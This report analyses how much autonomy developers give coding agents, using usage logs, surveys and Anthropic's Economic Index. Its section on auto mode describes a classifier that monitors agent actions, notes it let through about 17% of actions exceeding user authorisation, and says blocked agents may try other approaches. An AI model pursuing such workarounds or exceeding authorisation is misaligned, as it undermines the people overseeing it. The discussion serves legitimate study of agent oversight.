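# How Much Autonomy Developers Give Coding Agents: Evidence from Usage Data, Surveys and Interviews

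## What a developer decides when using a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and takes many steps toward a programming goal. Earlier code-completion tools only proposed the next few lines while a person typed. An agent can change a project, run the result, read the error message and try again, sometimes for a long time with nobody at the keyboard. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot.

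Because a coding agent takes actions, its user has to decide how much autonomy to give it. Autonomy here means how far an agent works without human direction or approval in actual use. Developers set it through a series of small choices rather than a single setting. They make some of these choices before the work starts and some while the agent is running, and they make many of them by leaving a default unchanged.

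### From prompt to stop

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file on its own, so a surrounding program gives it a list of tools (read this file, search for this word, run this command) and runs the tool named in the model's output. Each use of a tool is called a tool call, or action.

Work starts when the developer types a prompt. The program sends the prompt and a list of tools to the model, which usually responds with a tool call. The program checks whether the call is allowed, runs it if so, and adds the result, such as the contents of a file or the output of a failed test, to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another tool call based on that result. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call, typically with a summary or a question. The agent then stops and waits for the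 developer.

A turn is everything the agent does between one user prompt and the point where it stops. A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent, made up of one or more turns. In usage data, a three-hour session may consist of one long turn or forty short ones, which are very different amounts of autonomy.

A small job might be adding a rate limit to a web service, which answers requests from other programs. The developer asks the agent to limit each client to 100 requests per minute and to write tests. The agent searches for the code that receives requests, reads three files, edits one, creates a test file and runs the tests. One test fails because the counter never resets, so the agent edits the counter, runs the tests again and stops with a short summary. It has made nine tool calls in one turn. When the developer then asks for an exemption for the company's own monitoring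 system, a second turn begins in the same session.

### Five choices in one job

A developer who needs a rate limit could write it herself. In a framework she knows well, it might take ten lines, and explaining the job to an agent could take longer than doing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half (51%) keep a task for themselves when they want to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, regardless of whether the agent could do it.

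If she does delegate, she chooses how much to ask for in one prompt. She can ask only where a rate limit would go, read the answer, and then ask for the next piece. She can ask for the whole feature at once. Or she can ask the agent to protect the service from abuse and let it choose even the limit. The larger the request, the more design choices the agent makes before anyone reviews its work. A developer who specifies only the limit also leaves the agent to decide where to store the request count, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice. If the agent stores a separate count in each server's memory and the service runs on three servers, a client may be able to make up to three times as many requests as the limit allows.

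She also determines which actions need her approval. The permission settings handle this, and they are intricate enough to need their own explanation below.

Once the agent is running, a developer can do something else or follow its output and interrupt it, which means stopping it while it is still working. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Watching can partly replace approving, because a developer who lets the agent edit files without approval can still stop it when it opens the wrong file. But watching works badly against fast mistakes, since a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

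The last choice is how to check the result. Wu and colleagues found that 63% compared the agent's output against the requirements, 56% inspected the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed), and 38% relied on automated tests. In the rate-limit job, passing tests would be rather weak evidence, since the same agent wrote them. If it took "per client" to mean "per network address", so that everyone in one office shares a single allowance, its tests probably share the mistake. A diff shows only the code and would not reveal that the agent had read a file of passwords along the way, so reviewing the code does not replace approving the agent's actions.

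A developer who is strict about one of these choices can be looser about another. Someone who asks for one small piece at a time can give the agent loose permissions with less risk, and someone who checks every line afterwards has less need to watch the agent work. A figure for any one choice, such as the share of users who approve actions automatically, is therefore a poor measure of overall autonomy.

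### What the permission settings mean

A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it takes a particular action. Coding agents differ in exactly when they show one. Claude Code is a useful example because much of the usage data comes from it.

In the strictest ordinary setting, the developer approves actions one at a time. Claude Code calls this "Manual" mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it can read files inside the project without approval.

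An allow-rule is a saved rule that lets a class of commands run without a permission prompt. If a developer saves one for the project's test command, the agent can run the tests without asking, but other commands still trigger a prompt. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode. The effect of an allow-rule depends on how broad it is. A rule that covers any Python command permits whatever a Python program can do, which is nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that many users set up such blanket rules for convenience. So a user in Manual mode may still have waived most of the prompts.

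Auto-approve is the general term for any setting that lets an agent act without the user approving each action. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode is a partial form that covers edits and a few common file commands, such as copying, moving and deleting, inside the working folder.

Bypass mode gives the agent the most autonomy. It switches off permission prompts and safety checks, and its command-line option includes the word "dangerously". Deny rules still apply, however, and Anthropic keeps a short list of actions, including dangerous deletions, that still trigger a prompt or a refusal, though the user can turn off the deletion prompt too.

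In auto mode, a language model classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Read-only actions and edits inside the project mostly skip this check. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests that no rule already covers. Anthropic says the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive rationalisation can't affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to prompting the user.

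Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The sample of 52 is small, and Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass permissions, but arguably worse for people who carefully approve every action. That assessment seems fair.

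In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the developer accepts. When accepting, the developer also chooses how the agent will carry out the plan. One option starts auto mode, and another keeps manual approval of each edit. A developer may therefore read a plan closely and then not approve any of the individual steps.

For the rate-limit job, the settings work out like this:

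| Action | Manual | Accept edits | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source files | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the request-handling code | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests, with no allow-rule | Asks | Asks | Classifier decides | Runs |
| Deploy the new version to production | Asks | Asks | Classifier blocks by default | Runs |

When auto mode launched, users had to switch it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In recent versions, Anthropic makes it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A developer who never changes the settings now lets the agent do much more without asking than under the old default, so any figure on approval habits needs a date.

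### Ability, permission and actual autonomy

What a model can do alone, what the user permits, and what the agent actually does alone can differ widely, though discussions of agent autonomy tend to treat them as the same thing. In the rate-limit job, suppose the model could complete a programming task that takes a person a full day, and the developer has chosen bypass mode. The agent still makes only nine tool calls, because the job is small.

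Developers can also supervise an agent less than their permission setting suggests. A developer in Manual mode who presses "yes" at every prompt without reading it has permitted nothing in advance, but the agent is working with almost no supervision. Researchers who looked only at the setting would class this developer as cautious.

Permission and behaviour are not fully independent. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Instructions in the prompt can likewise restrict what the agent may do. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send the code to the shared repository. That restriction lasts only while the message stays in the text the classifier reads, and the message can be lost when a long session is condensed. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone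 who needs a guarantee.

In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of agent autonomy, each defined by the user's role. From least autonomy to most, the user is roughly an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent; a consultant, who gives advice when the agent, now in the lead, needs it; an approver, who signs off on risky or pre-specified steps; or an observer, who only monitors.

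The roles are useful terms, but they are awkward to use in a survey. Wu and colleagues first based their autonomy question on them, and pilot participants found the options "difficult and time-consuming to interpret". One likely reason is that a developer takes on several roles in a single job, and may be a collaborator on the plan, an observer while the tests run and an approver when the agent wants to install a library. The researchers replaced the roles with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. People can answer that quickly, but the answers are somewhat vague because two people may mean different things by a 4.

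### How many developers use agents

Use of agents grew quickly between 2025 and 2026, although surveys disagree about how much. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey of developers. In 2025, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work, including 14.1% who used them daily and 9% who used them weekly.

By late April 2026 that heading was out of date. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller follow-up survey, reported that 59% of respondents used agents and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Its 1,100 respondents included executives, students and other professionals, but the mix of jobs probably did not distort the total much, since the figure for full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and the server side of an application, was also 59%. Oddly, the share who used neither agents nor any other AI tool rose too, from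 14% to 21%. The two surveys may have sampled different sorts of people, so the near-doubling in agent use should be treated as approximate.

The full 2026 survey does not settle the matter, because its headline figure pools coding assistants with agents and so cannot extend the series from 31% to 59%. Libnanews' *Developers* gives that figure as 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question on use between June and August. Stack Overflow had also reworded its general question on AI use, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) documents. It recruited volunteers for the survey, mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

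JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. In Stack Overflow's April follow-up, 50% used them at least weekly. Differences in who answered and in what they counted as an agent probably explain more of the 40-point gap than a few months of growth. JetBrains describes its sample as globally representative, but it sells programming tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Together, the surveys suggest that by mid-2026 most developers used agents at least some of the time, and that between 50% and 90% used them at least weekly.

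## Where the evidence comes from and what each source counts

The main evidence on how much a coding agent does before anyone approves, interrupts or corrects it comes from four sources. Adoption surveys don't measure this, because they count the developers who use agents. Two of the four sources are studies of Claude users by Anthropic, which makes Claude: *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026). The third, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected logs from developers who agreed to make their sessions public. For the fourth, Wu and colleagues asked developers directly.

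| Source | Sample | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Claude Code sessions (500,000 for some results, all interactive use for others) and 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Turns, sessions, tool calls |
| Anthropic, June | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people | October 2025 to April 2026 | Sessions, and decisions within them |
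| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects | January to September 2026 | Turns, sessions, lines of code |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | August and September 2026 | People |

### Anthropic's two studies

The February study combines data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API (application programming interface), through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and time each turn. It cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it drew a random sample of individual API tool calls and examined each with the instructions and conversation that preceded it.

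Sampling tool calls gives more weight to jobs with many steps. If one coding job takes 100 tool calls and ten meeting-reminder jobs take two each, coding is one job in eleven but 83% of the calls. Even with this weighting, software engineering made up only about half of Anthropic's API sample, so the API figures describe a mixture of agents, not just coding agents.

The Claude Code sample also varies from one result to the next. Anthropic used all interactive sessions to measure turn length and 500,000 sessions to compare simple tasks with complex ones. To study tenure, meaning how long or for how many sessions a person has used a tool, it included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so nobody in that analysis had used Claude Code for more than about five months. A user who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the users with the most sessions were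 also unusually heavy users.

The June study is broader but has less data on each person, averaging fewer than two sessions per user. Most of its measures describe a whole session: what kind of work it involved, who made the decisions, how well the user seemed to understand the task, and whether it succeeded. It covers Claude Code in the command line, on Claude.ai and in the desktop app.

### Logs that anyone can read

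SWE-chat draws on public GitHub repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of changes to them. Developers who join install a free tool from a company called Entire, which records their prompts and the agent's replies and tool calls. The tool links this record to commits, the sets of changes that developers save to the project's history, and works out which committed lines the agent wrote.

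As of September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from 589 users. It covers eight widely used agents, though about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. Outside researchers can read these sessions, unlike Anthropic's transcripts, and dispute how Baumann and colleagues classified them.

This openness makes the sample unusual. People who install a new logging tool and publish their conversations with an agent are early adopters, and their work is open source. A bank's developers, working on old and poorly documented private code, may behave quite differently. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, a company that builds tools for recording agents, so its staff noticeably affect the totals.

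The collection also misses some failures. If a developer throws away everything an agent produced, there is no commit, so the session is never collected. Nobody knows how many sessions are lost this way, but Baumann and colleagues estimated the possible effect on their success rating, which averages 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would drop to 65.9. At 30%, it would drop to 51.2.

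The collection keeps growing, and its results change with it. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories, and 85% of its sessions came from Claude Code. Between April and September, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the people and tools in the sample also changed. The measure covers only 47.7% of sessions, because the rest don't match cleanly to particular commits.

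### From 583 survey responses to 203

Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn posts and referrals, then used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. Respondents could earn US$6 for a valid response, an incentive that also attracts careless respondents and bots.

The researchers first removed 122 of the 583 submissions, including 43 duplicates, 38 incomplete responses, 27 that failed attention checks and five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. That left 461 submissions.

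Most of the remaining exclusions were responses completed too quickly. The median completion time in the pilot was 24 minutes. Times in the LinkedIn and referral group formed a fast cluster and a slow one, so Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model made of two overlapping distributions. In that model, a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either cluster. They removed the 251 responses in that group that took less than 13 minutes, about two-thirds of those still in it. No Prolific responses were removed for speed. Finally, the team examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and dropped seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

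Such a large cut could remove real developers who answered quickly. As a check, the researchers repeated their main analyses separately for the 124 people who came through LinkedIn and referrals and the 79 from Prolific. The key estimates pointed in the same direction in both groups, which is fairly reassuring because the time limit had not affected the Prolific group. The sample is still not representative, since the participants are volunteers, 64% live in the United States and half use agents every day.

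Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve various actions without close review, but they didn't ask about allow-rules. A developer with a very broad allow-rule may see two permission prompts a day and read both carefully. She can truthfully answer that she rarely approves anything without review, even though her agent takes hundreds of actions she never sees.

### How a model labels transcripts

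Some measures need little interpretation. Software can record when a turn starts and ends, and SWE-chat's logs mark interruptions. Other measures require judgment, such as whether a task was complex or whether a person was steering the agent. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the transcripts, so they use a classifier, a language model that reads each transcript and assigns it to a category. This is a different task from approving or blocking actions in auto mode.

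The researchers write a question and a set of possible answers, including one for inconclusive transcripts. Claude reads each transcript and chooses an answer, and the researchers then analyze the totals. In the February study, Anthropic also grouped similar actions into clusters and excluded any cluster with too few tool calls or customers. Excluding small clusters protects privacy but hides rare uses, some of which may be the riskiest.

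The classifier's task is harder in the June study, where it lists the meaningful decisions in a session and credits each one to Claude or the user. It also sorts them into planning decisions (the goal, the general approach and when the job is finished) and execution decisions (details such as which files, code and commands to use). In the rate-limit job from earlier, the developer chose the limit and the exemption for the monitoring system, and the agent chose where to store the request count. If the classifier treats the storage choice as planning, the developer made two of three planning decisions, or 67%, but if it treats that choice as execution, she made both planning decisions, or 100%. Both readings are defensible, so these percentages are better for comparing groups of sessions than for measuring a single session exactly.

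Anthropic checked its classifier's labels against telemetry, the data that software records automatically as it runs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That is one of the easiest labels to get right, so the result provides little evidence that the classifier can tell who made a decision. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger reference model and found agreement on the majority of sessions. A majority could be barely more than half, and two language models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says human labels may not offer a firm standard either, because Claude Code sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

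The February study reports a clear error in how it measures human involvement. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing anything, as when an agent moderates a forum and reads users' posts. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds cover only what appears in the transcript, so they leave out cases where a customer's employee reviews the agent's work in another program.

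Errors in two labels can also be related. The June study's classifier rates a user's task expertise, meaning how well the person appears to understand the task, partly by whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A finding that experts correct the agent more often would therefore partly reflect how expertise was rated. The link between expertise and success could have a similar problem, since a classifier may rate a user as more competent because the session went well. Anthropic's stricter measure, "verified success", limits this problem by requiring hard evidence such as a matching commit or a passing test.

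Baumann and colleagues could validate their labels more directly because they could read the sessions. Two of the researchers agreed on definitions using ten examples, labelled another 90 separately, and settled their disagreements to produce 100 reference labels. They tested 9 to 11 language models on each task against these labels.

The results were mixed for pushback, where the user corrects or rejects the agent's work, or reports a failure in it, after a turn has ended. The two people agreed on whether a prompt was pushback 94% of the time before discussing their differences. The model that labelled the full collection matched the reference labels 79% of the time, or 67% when it also had to name the type of pushback. A larger model matched them 83% and 74% of the time, but it cost too much to run on every prompt with the whole preceding conversation.

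Whether 79% accuracy is good enough for a rough total depends on the direction of the errors. In 100 turns, about 21 labels would be wrong. If ten harmless prompts are counted as pushback and eleven real cases are missed, the total is off by only one, but if nearly all the errors run one way, it is off by about 20. The accuracy figure is also uncertain. With only 100 test cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

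### The same interruptions, counted three ways

In the February study, Anthropic reports that newer users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. A session usually has several turns, so the share of sessions with at least one interruption is probably higher.

The June study puts a typical session at about four turns. Suppose every session has exactly four, and each turn has the same chance *p* of an interruption regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that one turn passes without an interruption is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all four do is (1 − *p*)⁴. The share of sessions with at least one interruption is therefore:

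1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

For *p* = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. For *p* = 9%, it is 1 − 0.91⁴, or 31.4%. So a 9% rate per turn could mean that nearly a third of experienced users' sessions contain an interruption.

But the turns in a session are probably not independent. Some developers watch the agent closely, while others leave it unattended. An agent that misunderstands a confusing project in one turn may well misunderstand it again in the next. Interruptions are then concentrated in fewer sessions, so a smaller share of sessions has at least one. For example, if a quarter of sessions have a 20% chance of interruption in each turn and the rest have none, the overall rate is still 5% of turns, but only 14.8% of sessions contain an interruption.

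With four turns per session, a 5% interruption rate per turn could mean that anywhere from 5% of sessions, if every turn in those sessions ends in an interruption, to 20%, if no session has more than one, are interrupted. For a 9% rate, the range is 9% to 36%. The estimates are 18.5% and 31.4% if interruptions are independent across turns. Both are close to the top of their ranges, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. Variation in session length lowers them slightly. If half of all sessions had one turn and half had seven, the average would still be four, but the 5% rate would give 17.6% of sessions.

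Changing the denominator can erase the difference between the two groups. Suppose experienced users ask for more at once and need only two turns per session. At 9% per turn, 17.2% of their sessions would contain an interruption, slightly less than the 18.5% for newer users with four turns. Or, if newer users' turns contained 10 actions and experienced users' turns contained 18, both groups would interrupt once every 200 actions. These session and turn lengths are made up, but they show why the claim that experienced users interrupt more often should specify "per turn".

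Wu and colleagues' percentages give every developer equal weight, whereas log data give more weight to developers who use agents more. In a group of ten developers, for example, nine might each run one session a week and approve each action, while the tenth runs 21 sessions a week on auto-approve. Only 10% of the developers would then use auto-approve, but 70% of the sessions would run on it.

### What the records leave out

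The most important omission is probably non-interactive use, in which a script or schedule starts the agent and nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic excludes these runs from the June study, though it calls them a substantial share of activity. The Claude Code results in the February study also cover only interactive sessions. Both studies therefore leave out some of the most autonomous use.

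Both also cover a single company's models. Respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues used a wider range of tools, and 74% used at least three. A developer who gives small jobs to Claude Code and long ones to Codex would look cautious in Anthropic's data.

The sources also contain little about real-world outcomes. Anthropic can tell that a session ended with passing tests, but not whether anyone used the code afterwards. SWE-chat records what developers committed, though they may delete that code later. Anthropic can't always distinguish real actions from tests in the API tool calls. Some of the apparent financial trades may never have taken place, and several of the riskiest clusters look like security evaluations.

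### Who benefits from the findings

Anthropic sells the product it is studying, so it benefits commercially if people conclude that developers learn to trust agents and still supervise them well. In the February study, Anthropic also advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may well be right, but such rules would also make Claude Code less convenient to use.

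None of this shows that the figures are wrong. Anthropic publishes its classification prompts and states several limits that weaken its own conclusions. Outsiders can criticise the prompts, but they can't rerun them on the same transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot with a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). The groups designed their own studies and got access to aggregate data, but Anthropic chose the groups and still holds the transcripts.

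Separate data provide a stronger check. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub data and, like Anthropic, finds that most sessions are short while a tiny fraction run very long. Its dataset is also private. Baumann and colleagues restricted part of their analysis to Claude Code to compare it with Anthropic's results. The turn lengths they found were broadly consistent with Anthropic's, but the agent stopped to ask the user something far less often than Anthropic reported. Different users, later versions of the product or different definitions could each explain the gap.

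### What people report and what logs record

Unlike surveys, logs don't depend on what developers remember. Developers can misjudge even their own speed. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. Survey respondents may also want to appear careful. Wu and colleagues tried to limit both problems by keeping their survey anonymous and asking about the past month, or the most recent typical working month, but their data are still developers' own accounts of what they do.

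Usage logs record approvals but not attention. A long turn without an interruption may mean that the developer watched every step and was satisfied, or that she was not watching. Self-report is often the only large-scale evidence of attention, even though people are likely to overstate how closely they watch.

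## Automation and augmentation in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. For each report, a classifier sorts a sample of conversations into types by how the person and the AI share the work. Some types count as automation, in which the AI does the task, and others as augmentation, in which the AI and the person work on it together. Automation can include work that a person is watching, so a high automation share does not necessarily mean that much of the work was unsupervised.

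### Five types in two groups

| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task, and the user sends back results or comments as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
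| Validation | The user asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation |

A few conversations fit none of the five, about 3% on Claude.ai in November 2025.

Three invented exchanges about the rate-limit job illustrate the categories. In the first, a developer asks the agent to limit each client to 100 requests per minute and to write tests. The agent does both, the tests pass, and she closes the session. This is a directive exchange, so it counts as automation.

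In the second, she makes the same request, starts the service on her own machine and gets an error, which she pastes back without comment. The agent changes the code, but she gets another error and pastes that back too. The next version works. She has sent three prompts and done some of the testing, but contributed no ideas about the code. This is a feedback loop, which also counts as automation.

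In the third, she asks for a first version, reads it, and tells the agent to keep the request count in a shared database instead of each server's memory. After reading the next version, she asks for a clearer message to clients who reach the limit. She has again sent three prompts, but two of them now contain design decisions. This is task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

The second and third exchanges may take the same amount of her time. They differ in whether her messages report what happened or shape what the agent makes, but some messages could do both. If she had pasted the error and added that the counter probably never resets, a classifier could reasonably choose either type. In 2025, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a user sending errors back to Claude. Its June 2026 report instead uses a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. That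 second request looks a lot like task iteration because it expresses a preference.

Better tools can also turn one type of exchange into another. An agent that could start the service itself would have found both errors without her help, and the second exchange would have been directive. She would have done less of the work, but the automation share would have stayed the same because both types count as automation.

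### The April 2025 baseline

In *AI's impact on software development*, Anthropic (2025) applied these types to 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025. The sample came from Claude Code, which was new at the time, and from the chat service Claude.ai, where a filter picked out conversations about coding.

| | Claude Code | Claude.ai, coding only |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
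| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
| Automation, as published | 79% | 49% |

The two types add up to 79.6% and 48.8%, within a percentage point of the published totals. Feedback loops make up 45% of the automation on Claude Code. They also account for 14.5 of the 30.8 percentage points between the two products, or nearly half of the gap.

A person handed over a task with little further interaction in only about 44% of Claude Code conversations. Another 36% were feedback loops, in which the person came back with an error, a result or some other response, and these also counted as automation. Anthropic acknowledges that feedback loops still need user input, even if the user only pastes error messages, and it expected to have to extend its categories to cover agents.

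On Claude.ai, the share of feedback loops was 18.3 percentage points higher in coding conversations than in conversations on other subjects, while the share of directive conversations was 11.2 points lower. The combined automation share was therefore about 7 points higher for coding, although people handed over whole coding tasks less often than other tasks. In this case, a higher automation share went with more human involvement. Anthropic similarly noted that AI-assisted coding required a lot of human review and iteration even when Claude did most of the work.

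The 30-point gap between Claude Code and Claude.ai does not measure the effect of the product either, because developers may use a chat window to ask how something works and an agent to have it built. Learning conversations were indeed much rarer on Claude Code. The sample also excluded business plans on Claude.ai and probably leaned towards early adopters; about a third of Claude Code conversations served startups.

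### The Claude.ai series

Later reports cover all Claude.ai conversations, including those about recipes, essays and medical questions. The 49% for coding conversations in April 2025 therefore does not belong to the same series, although the August figure is also 49%.

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the automation and augmentation shares for January and November 2025, and the August shares can be calculated from the changes it reports. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a slight increase in augmentation in February 2026. The percentages for that month come from an outside summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026).

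| Data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | – |

Anthropic at first took the rise in directive conversations between January and August as a sign that people were increasingly delegating whole tasks. When the share fell in November, Anthropic concluded that the August figure overstated the pace but that the underlying trend was still towards automation. The share fell again in February, which makes that conclusion harder to support. Automation was still three percentage points above its January 2025 level, but that is a small increase over a year in which the models improved greatly.

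The November and February samples each contain a million Claude.ai conversations, so chance alone would move a share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Larger changes are harder to interpret, because they could reflect a change in how people work or a change in the product, the users or the classifier.

Anthropic suggests that new features may have encouraged collaboration in November. Claude.ai had gained file creation, a memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. This is plausible, because a user who receives a finished document in the chat has something concrete to revise. But Anthropic also switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the two reports. It says such changes tend to have modest effects on the labels, though the shift was only four or five points. The shift also appeared across many kinds of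 work, which could be explained by either new features available to everyone or the new classifier.

Developers also moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code. This removed relatively automated conversations from Claude.ai, but the direct effect on its overall automation share was probably small. Tasks that were mostly coding-related fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. If the automation share was about 7 percentage points higher for coding than for other uses, as in April, that drop would lower the overall share by only 0.4 points. The effect would be larger if the developers who left were the ones who delegated most.

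In February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays and partly because new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The small increase in augmentation came from learning and validation. Anthropic also reports an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather. These questions fit the definition of learning because they ask for information, so they would probably count as augmentation even though they involve no collaboration.

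A change in who uses Claude can affect the average automation share as much as a change in how people use it. In a sample of about 9,700 survey respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, women made up 12% and had an automation share 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after accounting for occupation. If women became 30% of users and that difference held, the average would fall by 1.3 points even if no one changed how they used Claude, which is more than the whole change between November and February. The mix of new and long-standing users also matters, because long-standing users make fewer directive requests.

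### Why automation fell on the API

Automation has been much more common on Anthropic's API than on Claude.ai. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business API uses as automation, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai uses. In November 2025, automation made up about 75% of API use, and 64% of API records were directive.

Part of that high share comes from how Anthropic counts. Anthropic can't group API requests into sessions, so each record is a single prompt and response. A person and an agent might go back and forth ten times, but each record shows only one of those exchanges, which is unlikely to look like collaboration on its own.

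Automation on the API fell sharply in February 2026. Anthropic shows the fall in an appendix chart but gives no cause for it in the main text. It does report that the sample had changed considerably, because Claude Code had grown to make up a large share of API traffic. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task.

This could lower the automation share even if customers didn't change their behavior. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier labels 80% of ordinary API records as automation but only 55% of Claude Code's fragments. If Claude Code supplies 20% of the records, the overall automation share is 75%. If Claude Code supplies 50%, the share drops to 67.5%. The effect could also go the other way, since a fragment could look like a plain instruction.

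Anthropic says that augmentation on the API increased only slightly while automation fell sharply. If both descriptions are accurate, many of the missing records must have ended up in neither group. That would make sense if more of the sample came from the middle of agent sessions. For example, a record whose input is a test result and whose output is a request to open another file doesn't fit any of the five types well.

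There is little sign that businesses were delegating less work to Claude. Two heavily automated uses, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled their share of API traffic over the same three months. Anthropic also describes the shift of coding to the API as a shift towards more automated workflows. The growth of Claude Code is therefore the best available explanation for the fall, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing the API series without Claude Code.

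### A separate score for autonomy

The January 2026 report added an "AI autonomy" score from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making users delegate to Claude. This is narrower than the usual meaning of autonomy because it covers the choices left to Claude but not whether anyone checks them.

A highly automated task can have a low autonomy score. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, where the user hands over the whole task but Claude has few decisions to make. Augmentation can also involve a lot of autonomy, for example if a developer spends ten rounds designing a game with Claude and lets it invent most of the rules.

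Claude.ai and the API rank in opposite orders on automation and autonomy. In November 2025, three-quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with less than half of Claude.ai conversations, but Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Many API requests probably leave Claude little to decide, such as requests to sort an email into one of several fixed categories.

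The score is fairly coarse. On Claude.ai, requests for help with software development and with everyday personal tasks both averaged about 3.5, although Claude estimated that the software requests would take a person nearly twice as long. The overall average rose from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February, according to Business Data Solutions. With a million conversations in each sample, even a change that small is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about how people work.

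Anthropic checked the Claude.ai scores against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. It checked the API scores against internal and synthetic data. It considers the scores directionally accurate, meaning they can show which of two groups has more autonomy but not exactly how much either has.

The June 2026 report uses the score in that way to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. (This appears to be the latest edition, based on the Index's public dashboard, which Anthropic last updated on 26 June 2026.) Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, roughly a tenth of the scale's range. It scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

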